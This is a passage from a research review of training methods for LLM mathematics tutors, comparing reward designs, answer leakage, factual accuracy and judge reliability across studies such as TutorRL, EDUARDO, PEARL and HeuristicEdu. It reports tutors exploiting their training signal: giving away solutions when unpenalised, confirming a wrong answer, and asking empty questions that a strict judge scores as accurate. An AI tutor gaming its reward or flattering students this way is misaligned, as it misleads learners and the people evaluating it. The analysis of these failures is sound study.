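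If λ is greater than 1, any accepted dialogue scores higher than any rejected one, since an accepted dialogue scores at least 0 and a rejected one at most 1 − λ.

The team also tried a "hard" version, in which every rejected dialogue scores −λ however well the student does afterwards.

### Group relative policy optimization

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each dialogue against the others about the same problem. Each dialogue receives an advantage:

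Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes the tutor's words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose four of the eight dialogues are like the accepted one above and four are like the rejected one. With λ = 0.75, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantage is +1 for asking questions and −1 for giving the answer. With λ = 0, asking questions earns a reward of 0.75 and giving the answer earns 1, so the signs reverse.

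In the ordinary version, the penalty has no effect when the judges reject all eight dialogues, because only differences within the group count. Every reward falls by the same λ, so the dialogue with the best student results still has the highest advantage, even if the tutor got those results by giving the answer away. In the hard version, eight rejected dialogues all get the same reward, so training on them doesn't favour giving the answer away. This may be why the hard version with λ = 1 leaked answers in only 5.3% of test dialogues, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary version with the same λ.

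GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every word the tutor wrote in a dialogue. If the tutor makes a false statement and the student solves the problem anyway, training can make the false statement more likely.

### How the penalty changed the results

The team tested each tutor on the 500 held-out problems and used Gemma3-27B, a model from a different family, as the judge. The solve-rate gain is the student's solve rate after the dialogue minus the rate before it.

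| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Dialogues with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution. The student's solve rate rose to about 60%, close to the untrained tutor's own 66%, which is roughly what one would expect if the student copied the tutor's answers, right or wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1.5, the tutor leaked solutions far less often than the base model did, and the student still gained nearly twice as much as with the base model.

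Between these extremes, neither leakage nor the solve-rate gain fell steadily as λ increased. Leakage rose from 10.6% to 18.4% when λ went from 0.75 to 1, and the solve-rate gain rose again at λ = 1.25. With 500 dialogues per tutor, chance in the test alone would rarely produce a 7.8-point difference in leakage. But the team apparently trained only one tutor at each setting, and they warn that this kind of training can be unstable, so a second run might have ranked the tutors differently. The table supports the claim that a penalty reduces leakage, but it does not justify a precise choice of λ.

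The tutor with λ = 0.75 had a slightly larger solve-rate gain and less leakage than the one with λ = 1. The λ = 1 tutor is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, the set of tutors that no other tutor beats on both measures, although Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their tutors as lying on it.

The amount of leakage also depends heavily on how it is defined. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested a released version of TutorRL with a different prompt, a different judge and a stricter rule. Under their rule, a tutor also leaked if it named the key method before the student had tried anything, or left the student only arithmetic to do. By this standard, TutorRL leaked in 83% of dialogues and its base model in 93%.

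### What the results do not measure

The frontier compares student solve rate with leakage, and a tutor could do well on both while making false statements. A mistake lowers the reward only if it worsens the student's final answers or happens to make the judges reject the dialogue.

One of the paper's examples contains such an error. In the problem, a student means to press the square key on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The original number was 81, so the correct answer is 81² = 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 led the simulated student to 81, said that 81 was correct, and praised the student for working it out alone. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this dialogue as an example of good guidance. Their example of bad guidance on the same problem comes from DeepSeek V3, a much larger general model, which worked through the whole solution but got the correct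 answer of 6,561.

In training, the student would probably have repeated the wrong answer, so r_sol would have been close to 0. The reward therefore discourages some mistakes, but the judges' part of it does not depend on whether a well-guided dialogue ends in the right answer.

A single dialogue can't show how often TutorRL makes mistakes. When Macina and colleagues had an LLM judge rate factual correctness, TutorRL scored slightly higher than its base model. *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* (2026) extends the method with a reward for the quality of the tutor's hidden reasoning, but its main measures are again solve rate, leakage and helpfulness.

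### Whether the tutors could still solve problems

To check whether training had made the tutors less capable, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested them on MMLU, GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also trained two comparison tutors from the same base model, one with SFT on about 14,000 examples from dialogues the judges had accepted, and the other with a version of DPO that compares whole conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

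| Tutor | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TutorRL, hard, λ = 1 | 77.9 → 77.3 | 86.8 → 86.1 | 75.4 → 73.6 |
| The same, with hidden reasoning | 77.9 → 77.1 | 86.8 → 85.3 | 75.4 → 76.8 |
| SFT | 77.9 → 79.3 | 86.8 → 79.5 | 75.4 → 66.0 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 77.9 → 78.0 | 86.8 → 87.0 | 75.4 → 76.4 |
| SocraticLM | 67.2 → 65.1 | 89.3 → 84.4 | 81.2 → 80.4 |

The RL tutors' changes in mathematics scores are small enough to be due to chance. On MATH500, for example, a fall of 1.8 points amounts to nine problems. The SFT tutor's losses of 7.3 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on MATH500 are too large to be explained by chance. On GSM8K, SocraticLM lost less than the SFT tutor but more than the RL tutors.

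The SFT tutor may have lost more ability than the RL tutor because of its learning rate as well as its training method. RL may disturb a model less because it trains on the model's own dialogues, but the SFT tutor's learning rate was also 40 times as high, so each training step could change the weights much more. The DPO tutor kept its ability but had hardly learned to teach, since it gave away answers in 35.6% of test dialogues, more than the base model.

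The benchmark table also covers only tutors with the hard penalty. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested three of the tutors without it on MathTutorBench, and the results were less reassuring.

| Task | Base | SFT | λ = 0 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Judging student solutions (F1) | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Locating the first mistake | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
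| Correcting the mistake | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Scaffolding, simple prompt | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The team singles out the tutor with λ = 0.75 as well balanced, but its problem-solving score fell from 0.87 to 0.79. This 8-point drop is nearly as large as the SFT tutor's and well outside the margin of error of about 3 points. It conflicts with the team's claim that their method preserves solving ability. The tutor that gave answers away freely (λ = 0) lost only 1 point, so the loss may come from learning to withhold answers. But the tutor with λ = 1.25 lost less than the one with λ = 0.75, so the loss does not consistently increase with the penalty.

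The measured loss in accuracy seems to depend heavily on the test. SocraticLM's solving score fell by 15 points on MathTutorBench but by only 4.9 on GSM8K in this study. The GSM8K prompts contained four solved problems, and Google's researchers had warned that such examples can make a tutor model return to the behavior it had before fine-tuning. The examples probably don't explain the whole difference, because SocraticLM lost less than 1 point on MATH500, where the prompts had no solved examples. Differences in how the tests extract and grade answers may also contribute.

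RL also made the tutors slightly worse at locating mistakes, by 3 to 4 points, as it did with Sherpa. SFT improved this skill but lowered the score for judging whole solutions from 0.63 to 0.27.

As in Google's check, the standard benchmarks leave accuracy during a tutoring conversation untested, such as whether a hint given halfway through is true.

The team did not test TutorRL with real students and used only mathematics problems. Even so, the model page for eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B-think*, the released version with hidden reasoning, lists interactive mathematics tutoring among its intended uses.

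### EDUARDO: no reward for a dialogue with an error

Two members of the TutorRL team, Macina and Sachan, later worked with Manu Kapur on EDUARDO, a method that makes correctness part of the reward. They argue that TutorRL's two terms conflict. Giving the answer away raises r_sol because the student attempts the same problem while able to see what the tutor said, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that gain.

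In EDUARDO, the student instead takes a test on a similar problem with different numbers or a different story. The software hides the tutor's messages but keeps the student's. If the student's solve rate rises, the reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. For example, a rise from 25% to 55% earns (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.4, before a deduction for very long messages or reasoning.

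The tutor receives this reward only if the dialogue passes two checks by an LLM judge that has the correct answer. The first check is for leakage. The second fails the dialogue if the tutor makes a mathematical error, rejects a correct step, confirms a wrong one, or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. If either check fails, the reward is −0.2, so one false statement can cancel the whole reward for the dialogue.

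Macina and colleagues tested the effect of the checks on a model with 4 billion parameters. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the model's factual correctness 4.19 out of 5 when training included both checks and 3.43 when it included neither. On single replies to real tutoring conversations from the MathDial collection, the scores were 3.79 and 3.22. The difference suggests that checking for errors in training helps, but the team removed both checks together, so their separate effects are unknown. The tutor trained without them also gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the other tutor. This may account for some of the difference in correctness, because a tutor that explains more has more opportunities to be wrong. The team trained only one tutor under each condition.

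Despite the check, the largest model (27 billion parameters) had a slightly lower rating in full dialogues after training, falling from 4.77 to 4.56. Its ratings on single replies hardly changed (4.12 to 4.15 on MathDial, and 4.50 to 4.45 on conversations from Eedi). One possible reason for the fall is that the training judge, Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode turned off, was no stronger than the tutor and would have missed some errors. Longer dialogues may also have contributed, since the trained tutor averaged 9.5 turns and the base model 7.1. The comparison is less informative for the smallest models because the base models often used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and sent the student empty messages.

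### PEARL: accuracy as one of eight scores

Another method, *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), treats accuracy as a score to raise instead of a condition to meet. Its reward model, used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, rates each dialogue on eight qualities. Three concern the content: accuracy, leakage and completeness. Four concern the teaching process: how well the tutor manages the amount of information, asks guiding questions, encourages reflection and adapts to the student. The last is emotional support.

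The accuracy score covers the tutor's explanations, calculations, guidance and feedback on the student's work, and the reward model has the reference answer and solution. This score is much closer to a measure of factual accuracy than TutorRL's r_sol, which depends on what the student does afterwards.

Adding the eight scores together would give accuracy too little weight if it varied less than the other scores. Suppose the accuracy scores for a group of dialogues are either 0.7 or 0.9, while the leakage scores are either 0.1 or 0.9. Differences in leakage would then affect the total four times as much as differences in accuracy. Chang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate advantage for each quality, as GRPO does for the whole reward, and then average the eight. If half the dialogues have the higher score and half the lower, the advantages are +1 and −1 for both qualities. Accuracy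 then has the same weight as each of the other qualities, but this is only an eighth of the total, so a dialogue with an error can still do well overall if it scores highly on the rest.

The team first trained the model with SFT on 193,000 examples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 played the tutor, then with RL. The table shows the accuracy scores from the team's own reward model.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average rounds per dialogue |
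|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| After SFT | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| After SFT and the full RL method | 94.0 | 6.9 |

SFT lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, and RL then raised it above its original level. An SFT tutor trained on dialogues with SocraticLM's simulated student was less accurate than the first SFT tutor, scoring 79.7. Dialogues after SFT and after RL were almost the same length, so the tutor did not regain accuracy by saying less. DeepSeek-V3.2 may not have been a better source of mathematics than Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it was teaching. The team's reward model gave DeepSeek-V3.2 89.8 for accuracy, slightly more than Qwen3-30B-A3B, but an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave it 81.6 and Qwen3-30B-A3B 85.7.

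The 94.0 is probably too high, because RL had trained the tutor to score well on the same reward model that then graded it. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 88.6. Two further tests replaced PEARL's simulated students with those from SocraticLM and MathDial and showed gains of 3.2 points and 1.0 point, though the team's reward model was again the grader. The most reasonable estimate is a gain of 1 to 3 points, which is small compared with the improvement in leakage control, from 41.1 to 76.5 in Gemini's ratings.

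In a blind comparison, experienced teachers preferred PEARL's dialogues 64% of the time and the base model's 31% of the time. They compared whole dialogues and did not rate accuracy separately.

Human ratings of an RL tutor's accuracy are rare, but *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from chess. It used a simulated student, trained on real players' games, to supply the reward for a chess tutor. Expert raters judged the resulting tutor more accurate than both the SFT version it started from and a tutor that had practised with GPT-5.4 as the student. As with PEARL's second stage, the comparison with the SFT version shows what RL added after SFT, but not whether the finished tutor was more accurate than the original base model.

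### HeuristicEdu: a penalty on scientific terms

HeuristicEdu, a tutor for Chinese primary-school science, had no correctness term in its reward. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on 797 dialogues and then with GRPO, using the reward

R = αR_cog + βR_eng − γR_dir

R_cog is higher when the tutor's reply calls for more demanding thinking than the student's question did. R_eng is higher when the reply contains features such as analogies and rhetorical questions, which tended to keep children talking. R_dir is a penalty for using key scientific terms that the student has not yet used. Suppose a question about plants has four key terms, and the student has just said "photosynthesis". If the tutor then uses "photosynthesis" and "chlorophyll", only "chlorophyll" counts, so R_dir is 1/4. With γ = 0.2, the reward falls by 0.05.

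A reply with a vivid but false analogy could score as well on these terms as one with a true analogy. The team's evaluation did not measure whether the tutor's statements were accurate either. Its main measure, scaffolding effectiveness, is the share of questions on which a simulated child expresses the right concept within four rounds and the tutor uses none of the key terms.

| Version | Scaffolding effectiveness | Dialogues with a leaked term |
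|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted to teach | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After SFT | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After RL with the penalty (γ = 0.2) | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| After RL without the penalty (γ = 0) | 63.3% | 13.3% |

Surprisingly, the tutor trained without the penalty did better on both measures. But the test had only 30 questions. The 20-point difference between 43.3% (13 questions) and 63.3% (19 questions) has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points, and the difference in leakage is only three questions, so the penalty may have had no effect.

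Other results from the study also suggest that the scores vary a lot between runs. The team combined the two measures into one score, scaffolding effectiveness minus half the leakage rate, and tested nine combinations of weights to find the best. Every combination with γ of at least 0.2 and β of at most 0.4 scored below zero. Yet the tutor in the table, which used γ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, scored 0.317.

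Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary in general, including precise words the tutor could have used as cues. They also think the penalty conflicted with the reward for engaging language. If they are right, such a penalty could harm conceptual accuracy as well as scaffolding. A tutor that avoids the word "photosynthesis" might tell a child that plants eat sunlight, which is easy to picture but wrong, because plants use the energy in light to make sugar.

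The team did not test this explanation directly. They did not count the scientific terms in each tutor's replies or ask anyone to check the replies for errors. The leakage figures also fit the explanation poorly, because a tutor that had learned to avoid scientific vocabulary should have leaked fewer key terms, but this one leaked them in more dialogues. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train several tutors with and without the penalty, count the technical terms each one uses, and have science teachers mark the explanations without knowing which tutor wrote them.

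## Tutors for correcting maths mistakes: fine-tuning that raised factual accuracy

In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (June 2026), Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence fine-tuned three models to respond to students' solutions to maths problems. Unlike the developers of HeuristicEdu, they trained their tutors directly on the difference between true and false replies. All three models became more accurate, and Qwen3-8B's share of factually correct replies rose from 13.7% to as much as 70.1%. It is fairly certain that accuracy rose, but the size of the gain depends on the strict LLM judge that assessed the replies. A second stage of training undid part of the gain in one of the three models, GPT-4.1-nano.

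### Good replies and spoiled copies

The first stage was SFT on about 200,000 tutor turns. Most came from SocraTeach, the generated dialogues behind SocraticLM, and 18,609 came from MathDial, in which people tutored a simulated student. The rest were replies to step-by-step solutions from MR-GSM8K and PRM800K, which the team treated as students' work although language models had written them. GPT-5 wrote a reply to each of 5,878 wrong solutions, given the correct solution and the location of the mistake. For 3,769 correct solutions, the team used stock replies such as "You got it right. Would you like more practice?"

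The second stage was DPO. GPT-4.1 wrote five worse versions of every reply that GPT-5 had written to a wrong solution, each made worse in one respect. This gave 5 × 5,878 = 29,390 pairs.

In one example, a petrol tank is 7/8 full, and after someone uses 12 gallons it is half full. The student correctly writes 7x/8 − 12 = x/2, where x is the tank's capacity, but then adds 96 to the wrong side while clearing the fractions and gets 64 gallons instead of 32. GPT-5's reply contained praise for the set-up and a question about which side gets the 96. The spoiled versions differed as follows.

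| Quality removed | Spoiled reply |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Confirms the wrong equation and the answer of 64 |
| Identifying the mistake | Praises the approach and mentions no mistake |
| Addressing the misconception | Gives general advice about combining like terms |
| Withholding the answer | Works through to 32 |
| Clarity | Asks a similar but vaguer question |

The loss for each pair is

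L = −w log σ(β[log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

where p is the probability that the model gives a reply, p₀ is the same probability before this stage, β is 0.3 and w is the weight of the pair. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.69 for a pair with a weight of 1. If the good reply becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.51. Pairs that differed in clarity had a weight of only 0.5, because the team found that many of the "unclear" replies were just as good as the originals.

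The five qualities came from an earlier paper, *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026), in which four annotators compared tutors' replies and then agreed on what mattered most. They ranked factual accuracy first, scaffolding third and withholding the final answer fifth.

### Accuracy after each stage

Petukhova and colleagues trained four versions of each Qwen tutor. One received only the dialogue. The others also received the gold solution, a flag marking the student's solution as correct or incorrect, or both. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply was factually correct on 1,000 test cases, divided equally among the four data sets.

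| Tutor | All replies | Student wrong | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 13.7% | 2.1% | 24.4% |
| SFT, dialogue only | 46.3% | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| SFT, flag and solution | 59.7% | 39.7% | 78.1% |
| SFT and DPO, flag and solution | 60.1% | 42.6% | 76.2% |
| The same, with 20,000 more pairs | 70.1% | 57.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, before training | 38.1% | 15.9% | 58.5% |
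| SFT, flag and solution | 84.4% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| SFT and DPO, flag and solution | 66.7% | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| SocraticLM | 50.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% |
| TutorRL-7B | 39.8% | 33.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

Most of the gain came from SFT, which targeted accuracy only through its examples. When Qwen3-8B was given the flag and solution, DPO added only 0.4 points to its score. Across the eight Qwen versions (two model sizes and four kinds of input), DPO raised overall accuracy in six and lowered it in two. With 1,000 replies from each tutor, the margin of error is about 4 points, and only one of the six gains exceeded that.

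The team then read the replies of its best Qwen tutor and found that it often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's solution. The team made 20,000 more pairs by changing numbers in good replies, and ran DPO again. Accuracy rose by 10 points. By GPT-5's classification, replies that misstated the problem fell from about 124 per 1,000 to 69, the largest drop of any kind of error. Training for factual accuracy therefore worked best when the false replies contained the kind of error the tutor made.

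The scores for SocraticLM and TutorRL-7B do not show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered their accuracy, because the team did not test their base models. Both tutors also received only the dialogue. TutorRL-7B's sample replies contain garbled text in mixed languages, which may have lowered its score.

### What the flag and the gold solution added

A simple yes-or-no flag helped more than a complete worked solution. These are the scores after SFT:

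| Input | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 43.1% | 46.3% |
| With the gold solution | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| With the flag | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| With both | 55.7% | 59.7% |

A tutor with the correct solution still has to compare it with the student's work, which language models often do badly. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a correct solution helped Llama3-70B. The model's F1 score for judging whole solutions rose from 0.66 to 0.89, but its score for finding the first wrong step rose only from 0.56 to 0.70.

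Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found a similar limit. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o located the first wrong step in 54.5% of solutions without the gold solution and 63.6% with it. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised for problem-solving, fell from 45.0% to 30.4% when given the gold solution. Because students' steps often differ from those in the gold solution, the researchers had each model rewrite it to follow the student's method. This raised Llama3-70B's score from 49.5% to 61.3%. Newer models are better at finding mistakes, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on MathTutorBench suggests, but the tutors in the 2026 study had at most 8 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4.1-nano, whose size OpenAI has not published.

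In many products, the developer can supply the solution along with the problem. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) argues that explaining an error then becomes a single-turn task, much simpler than a whole tutoring dialogue. The flag is harder to supply, because a person or a program has to check each student's work. If the check is wrong, the tutor will start from a false premise. Petukhova and colleagues did not test the effect of wrong checks, and they describe the results with extra information as upper bounds.

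Their flags were also crude. In the tutoring dialogues, the team marked every student turn before the last as incorrect, even if the student had just answered a guiding question correctly. In these cases, the flag meant only that the student had not finished the problem. A tutor trained on such labels may learn to give the flag too little weight.

### Why the base models scored so low

Qwen3-8B's 13.7% is surprisingly low for a model that solved more than 90% of MathTutorBench's problems. It also conflicts with an earlier result from *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of the same size, on tutoring turns from MathDial. GPT-4o, the judge, rated 82% of Llama's replies as accurate before any fine-tuning.

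The judge's instructions probably explain part of the difference. The judge, GPT-5, had to fail a reply for any factual issue, including numbers, calculations or details that were not in the problem or the student's earlier messages. Read literally, this rule could fail a reply for containing a correct but new calculation. It also penalises long replies. Suppose each sentence has a 15% chance of containing something the judge objects to. A 12-sentence reply would then pass 0.85¹² ≈ 14% of the time, and a 5-sentence reply 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%. A tutor could therefore gain 30 points by writing less, without any one sentence becoming more reliable. Petukhova and colleagues do not report reply lengths, but many of their training examples are only one or two sentences long.

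Strictness and length cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's own replies often worked through the full solution and still scored 96.2%. GPT-5 may have judged its own replies leniently, but GPT-4.1 also seems to have done well. Its error breakdown is consistent with 79 errors in total, which would make 92.1% of its replies correct if it answered the same 1,000 cases. The judge also saw a reference reply for each case, and half of these came from GPT-5, which could have favoured both GPT-5 and tutors trained on its replies.

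The paper also does not state whether the base models received only the dialogue or the flag and gold solution as well. If they had only the dialogue, the fair comparison for SFT is between 13.7% and 46.3%, and the higher scores partly reflect the extra information. If they had all three, training accounts for the whole rise, but it is even harder to explain why Qwen3-8B failed so often with the correct solution in its prompt. In either case, fine-tuning raised the score by more than 30 points.

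None of the published sample replies comes from a base model, so readers cannot check what the judge marked as inaccurate. Human annotators often described Qwen3-8B's replies before SFT as factually incorrect, which supports the claim that SFT made it more accurate. But the model's true accuracy before SFT was probably well above 13.7%, which would make the gain smaller than reported.

### Why GPT-4.1-nano lost accuracy after DPO

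The percentages for GPT-4.1-nano are consistent with a test set of 521 students who were right and 479 who were wrong. The tutor's correct replies fell from 844 with SFT to 667 with DPO, and 153 of the 177 fewer correct replies were to students who were right. For students who were wrong, the 5-point fall was within the margin of error.

After DPO, GPT-4.1-nano did worse with students who were right than with students who were wrong. This is unusual, because replying to a correct answer is normally easier. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams and found errors in about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers, compared with 3% on right ones. Every fine-tuned Qwen tutor also did better with students who were right.

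The preference pairs may have caused the fall. They all came from wrong solutions, so the preferred reply was always written for a student who had made a mistake. Replies that only praised the student or confirmed the answer appeared only as the rejected option, so the model may have learned to presume a mistake. This is an inference, since the team does not explain the fall.

In one published example, a student correctly calculated that 43 brownies at $3 and 23 slices of cheesecake at $4 raise $221. After SFT, GPT-4.1-nano praised the student and offered a summary. After DPO, it asked whether "23 slices of cheesecake" meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23, which are the same. SocraticLM had shown a similar fault when trained without correct answers.

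The Qwen tutors are a better test because the team trained them on the same pairs. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, between SFT and DPO without the 20,000 extra pairs.

| Input | Qwen3-4B, student wrong | Qwen3-4B, student right | Qwen3-8B, student wrong | Qwen3-8B, student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | +0.6 | −20.2 | +20.7 | −15.0 |
| With the gold solution | +12.1 | −2.3 | +12.3 | −7.9 |
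| With the flag | +3.2 | +1.4 | −7.5 | −24.6 |
| With both | +2.1 | −1.3 | +2.9 | −1.9 |

Accuracy fell in seven of eight cases when the student was right, and rose in seven of eight when the student was wrong. This is consistent with DPO teaching the tutors to assume that the student had made a mistake. The drops in accuracy were large when the tutor had only the dialogue, and nearly disappeared when it had both the flag and the solution.

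Qwen3-8B with only the flag does not fit the pattern, but something else seems to have gone wrong with that tutor. GPT-5 classified 61% of its errors after DPO as "other", compared with 5% before. That category includes typos, invented names and unrelated examples.

The other error categories also support the inference. When the models had only the dialogue, Qwen3-8B invented something about the student's solution in about 96 replies per 1,000 before DPO and 194 after. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 130 to 218. When the models had both the flag and the solution, the rate fell slightly for both. However, this breakdown does not separate students who were right from those who were wrong, and it does not cover the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1-nano.

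The pairs cannot be the only cause, though. The Qwen tutors with the flag and solution lost less than 2 points with students who were right, while GPT-4.1-nano lost 29 points with the same information. The team trained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the procedure differed, and DPO may have changed that model more. GPT-4.1-nano was also unusually prone to this kind of error before training, when about 480 of its 1,000 replies invented something about the student's work. SFT taught it to give stock praise for correct solutions, but DPO may have led it to invent things again. Researchers could test the explanation by adding pairs based on correct solutions, in which the good reply confirms the answer and the bad one invents a mistake.

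### Generic questions that avoid errors

A tutor can also avoid factual errors by asking a question that states nothing, as SocraticLM did in one test problem. Max has eight children. Six of them have eight children each, and the other two have five each. The student used seven instead of eight. SocraticLM replied, "How many children does Max have?" The answer is the first fact in the problem, so the question does not help the student find the mistake.

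Petukhova and colleagues found that SocraticLM often asked such questions, and they think this partly explains its 50.2%. The error categories are consistent with this explanation, since only about 15 of its 1,000 replies invented something about the student's solution, probably because it rarely discussed the solution.

The table combines two of GPT-5's ratings to check whether the new tutors gained accuracy in the same way. It shows what share of all replies to students who were wrong were factually correct and also clearly identified the mistake.

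| Tutor | Factually correct | Correct and clearly identified the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 2.1% | 2.1% at most |
| SFT, flag and solution | 39.7% | 16.9% |
| SFT and DPO, with 20,000 more pairs | 57.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, before training | 15.9% | 12.9% |
| SFT, flag and solution | 75.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT and DPO, flag and solution | 70.6% | 24.4% |
| SocraticLM | 51.2% | 2.3% |
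| TutorRL-7B | 33.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 91.6% |

The new tutors improved on the combined measure, so they did not become accurate only by becoming vague, but they improved less than on factual accuracy alone. With these students, SFT raised GPT-4.1-nano's factual accuracy by 60 points and its combined measure by 23. Some of the remaining replies may still have been good teaching, since Petukhova and Kochmar found that a reply can scaffold well without naming the mistake.

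The examples used in SFT strongly affect how vague a tutor becomes. Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the human tutors' turns from MathDial, many of which were short and simply asked the student to try again. Accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the share of replies that correctly pinpointed the mistake fell from 70% to 23%. When they trained the same base model on GPT-4o's replies instead, accuracy rose to 95% and mistake identification to 90%. Further training with DPO raised these to 97% and 92%, so accuracy and specificity can improve together. The scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also used GPT-4o to score the replies.

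An LLM judge may also overrate vague replies. When Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, an older Google model, on MathDial, a Llama judge rated 89% of its replies correct but only 1% targeted at the student's mistake. Teachers rated only 20% of the replies correct, though they rated only 45% of the human tutors' replies correct. The teachers' ratings are rough, since they covered only 40 conversations and the teachers agreed little with one another. Adding a description of the student's mistake to the model's input raised the teachers' ratings from 20% to 35% for correctness and from 7.5% to 20% for targeting.

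Some newer benchmarks treat vagueness as a failure. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) has a separate label for replies that are too vague to correct or teach. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) gives a tutor no credit for addressing a mistake if its response is generic. But its rule for answer leakage favours vague replies, because a question with no subject content is one of the few replies that clearly count as leak-free. Training a tutor on that rule alone would encourage empty questions.

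### Human preferences and conflicting judges

The team also asked ten annotators, all language-technology students or professors, to compare pairs of replies in 35 dialogues. They could choose one reply or call the two equally good or equally bad.

| Comparison | Share won by the tutor named first |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after SFT, against the base model | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after the final DPO, against the SFT version | 35.3% |
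| Qwen3-8B after the final DPO, against GPT-5 | 54.3% |

The remaining shares combine ties with wins for the other model, so the 35.3% does not mean that annotators preferred the SFT version. It is still weak evidence for DPO, which won outright in only about a third of cases. The 54.3% against GPT-5 is 19 wins in 35 dialogues. That lead could easily be due to chance if the other 16 were all losses, but it would be much more convincing if most were ties. Each comparison covered few dialogues, and most of the judgements came from a single annotator.

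The result against GPT-5 also reflects teaching style more than accuracy. Annotators who rejected GPT-5's reply did so most often because it revealed the final answer or scaffolded less well. As with GuideLM, people could prefer a tutor that made more factual errors than its rival. Annotators could also accept minor inaccuracies that did not much affect the reply, whereas GPT-5, as the judge, had to fail a reply for any error.

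The team used GPT-5 and LoMTL to judge teaching quality. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) built LoMTL by training a small Google model on human ratings of tutors' replies. LoMTL matched the human labels 72% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-5, but it tended to label replies "yes" when people had labelled them "no" or "to some extent".

The two judges often disagreed. GPT-5 rated 76% of its own factually correct replies to students who had made mistakes as making the next step clear, while LoMTL rated 20% that way. GPT-5's replies often gave the whole solution, leaving the student nothing to do. The judges also reached opposite conclusions about GPT-4.1-nano after DPO. GPT-5 judged that it clearly identified the mistake in 35% of the replies rated, down from 47% after SFT alone. LoMTL put the figure after DPO at 85% and ranked this version as the best tutor overall.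 A developer who relied on LoMTL would have chosen the DPO version, even though its share of factually correct replies was 18 percentage points lower.

All the study's accuracy figures come from GPT-5, because LoMTL does not rate factual accuracy. GPT-5's overall rankings agreed moderately with the annotators' choices (a kappa of 0.44, against 0.52 for LoMTL), but this does not show how often its accuracy ratings were right. Having mathematics teachers check a few hundred of the base models' replies would remove much of the doubt about the size of the gain.

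## Tutors that agree with students' wrong statements

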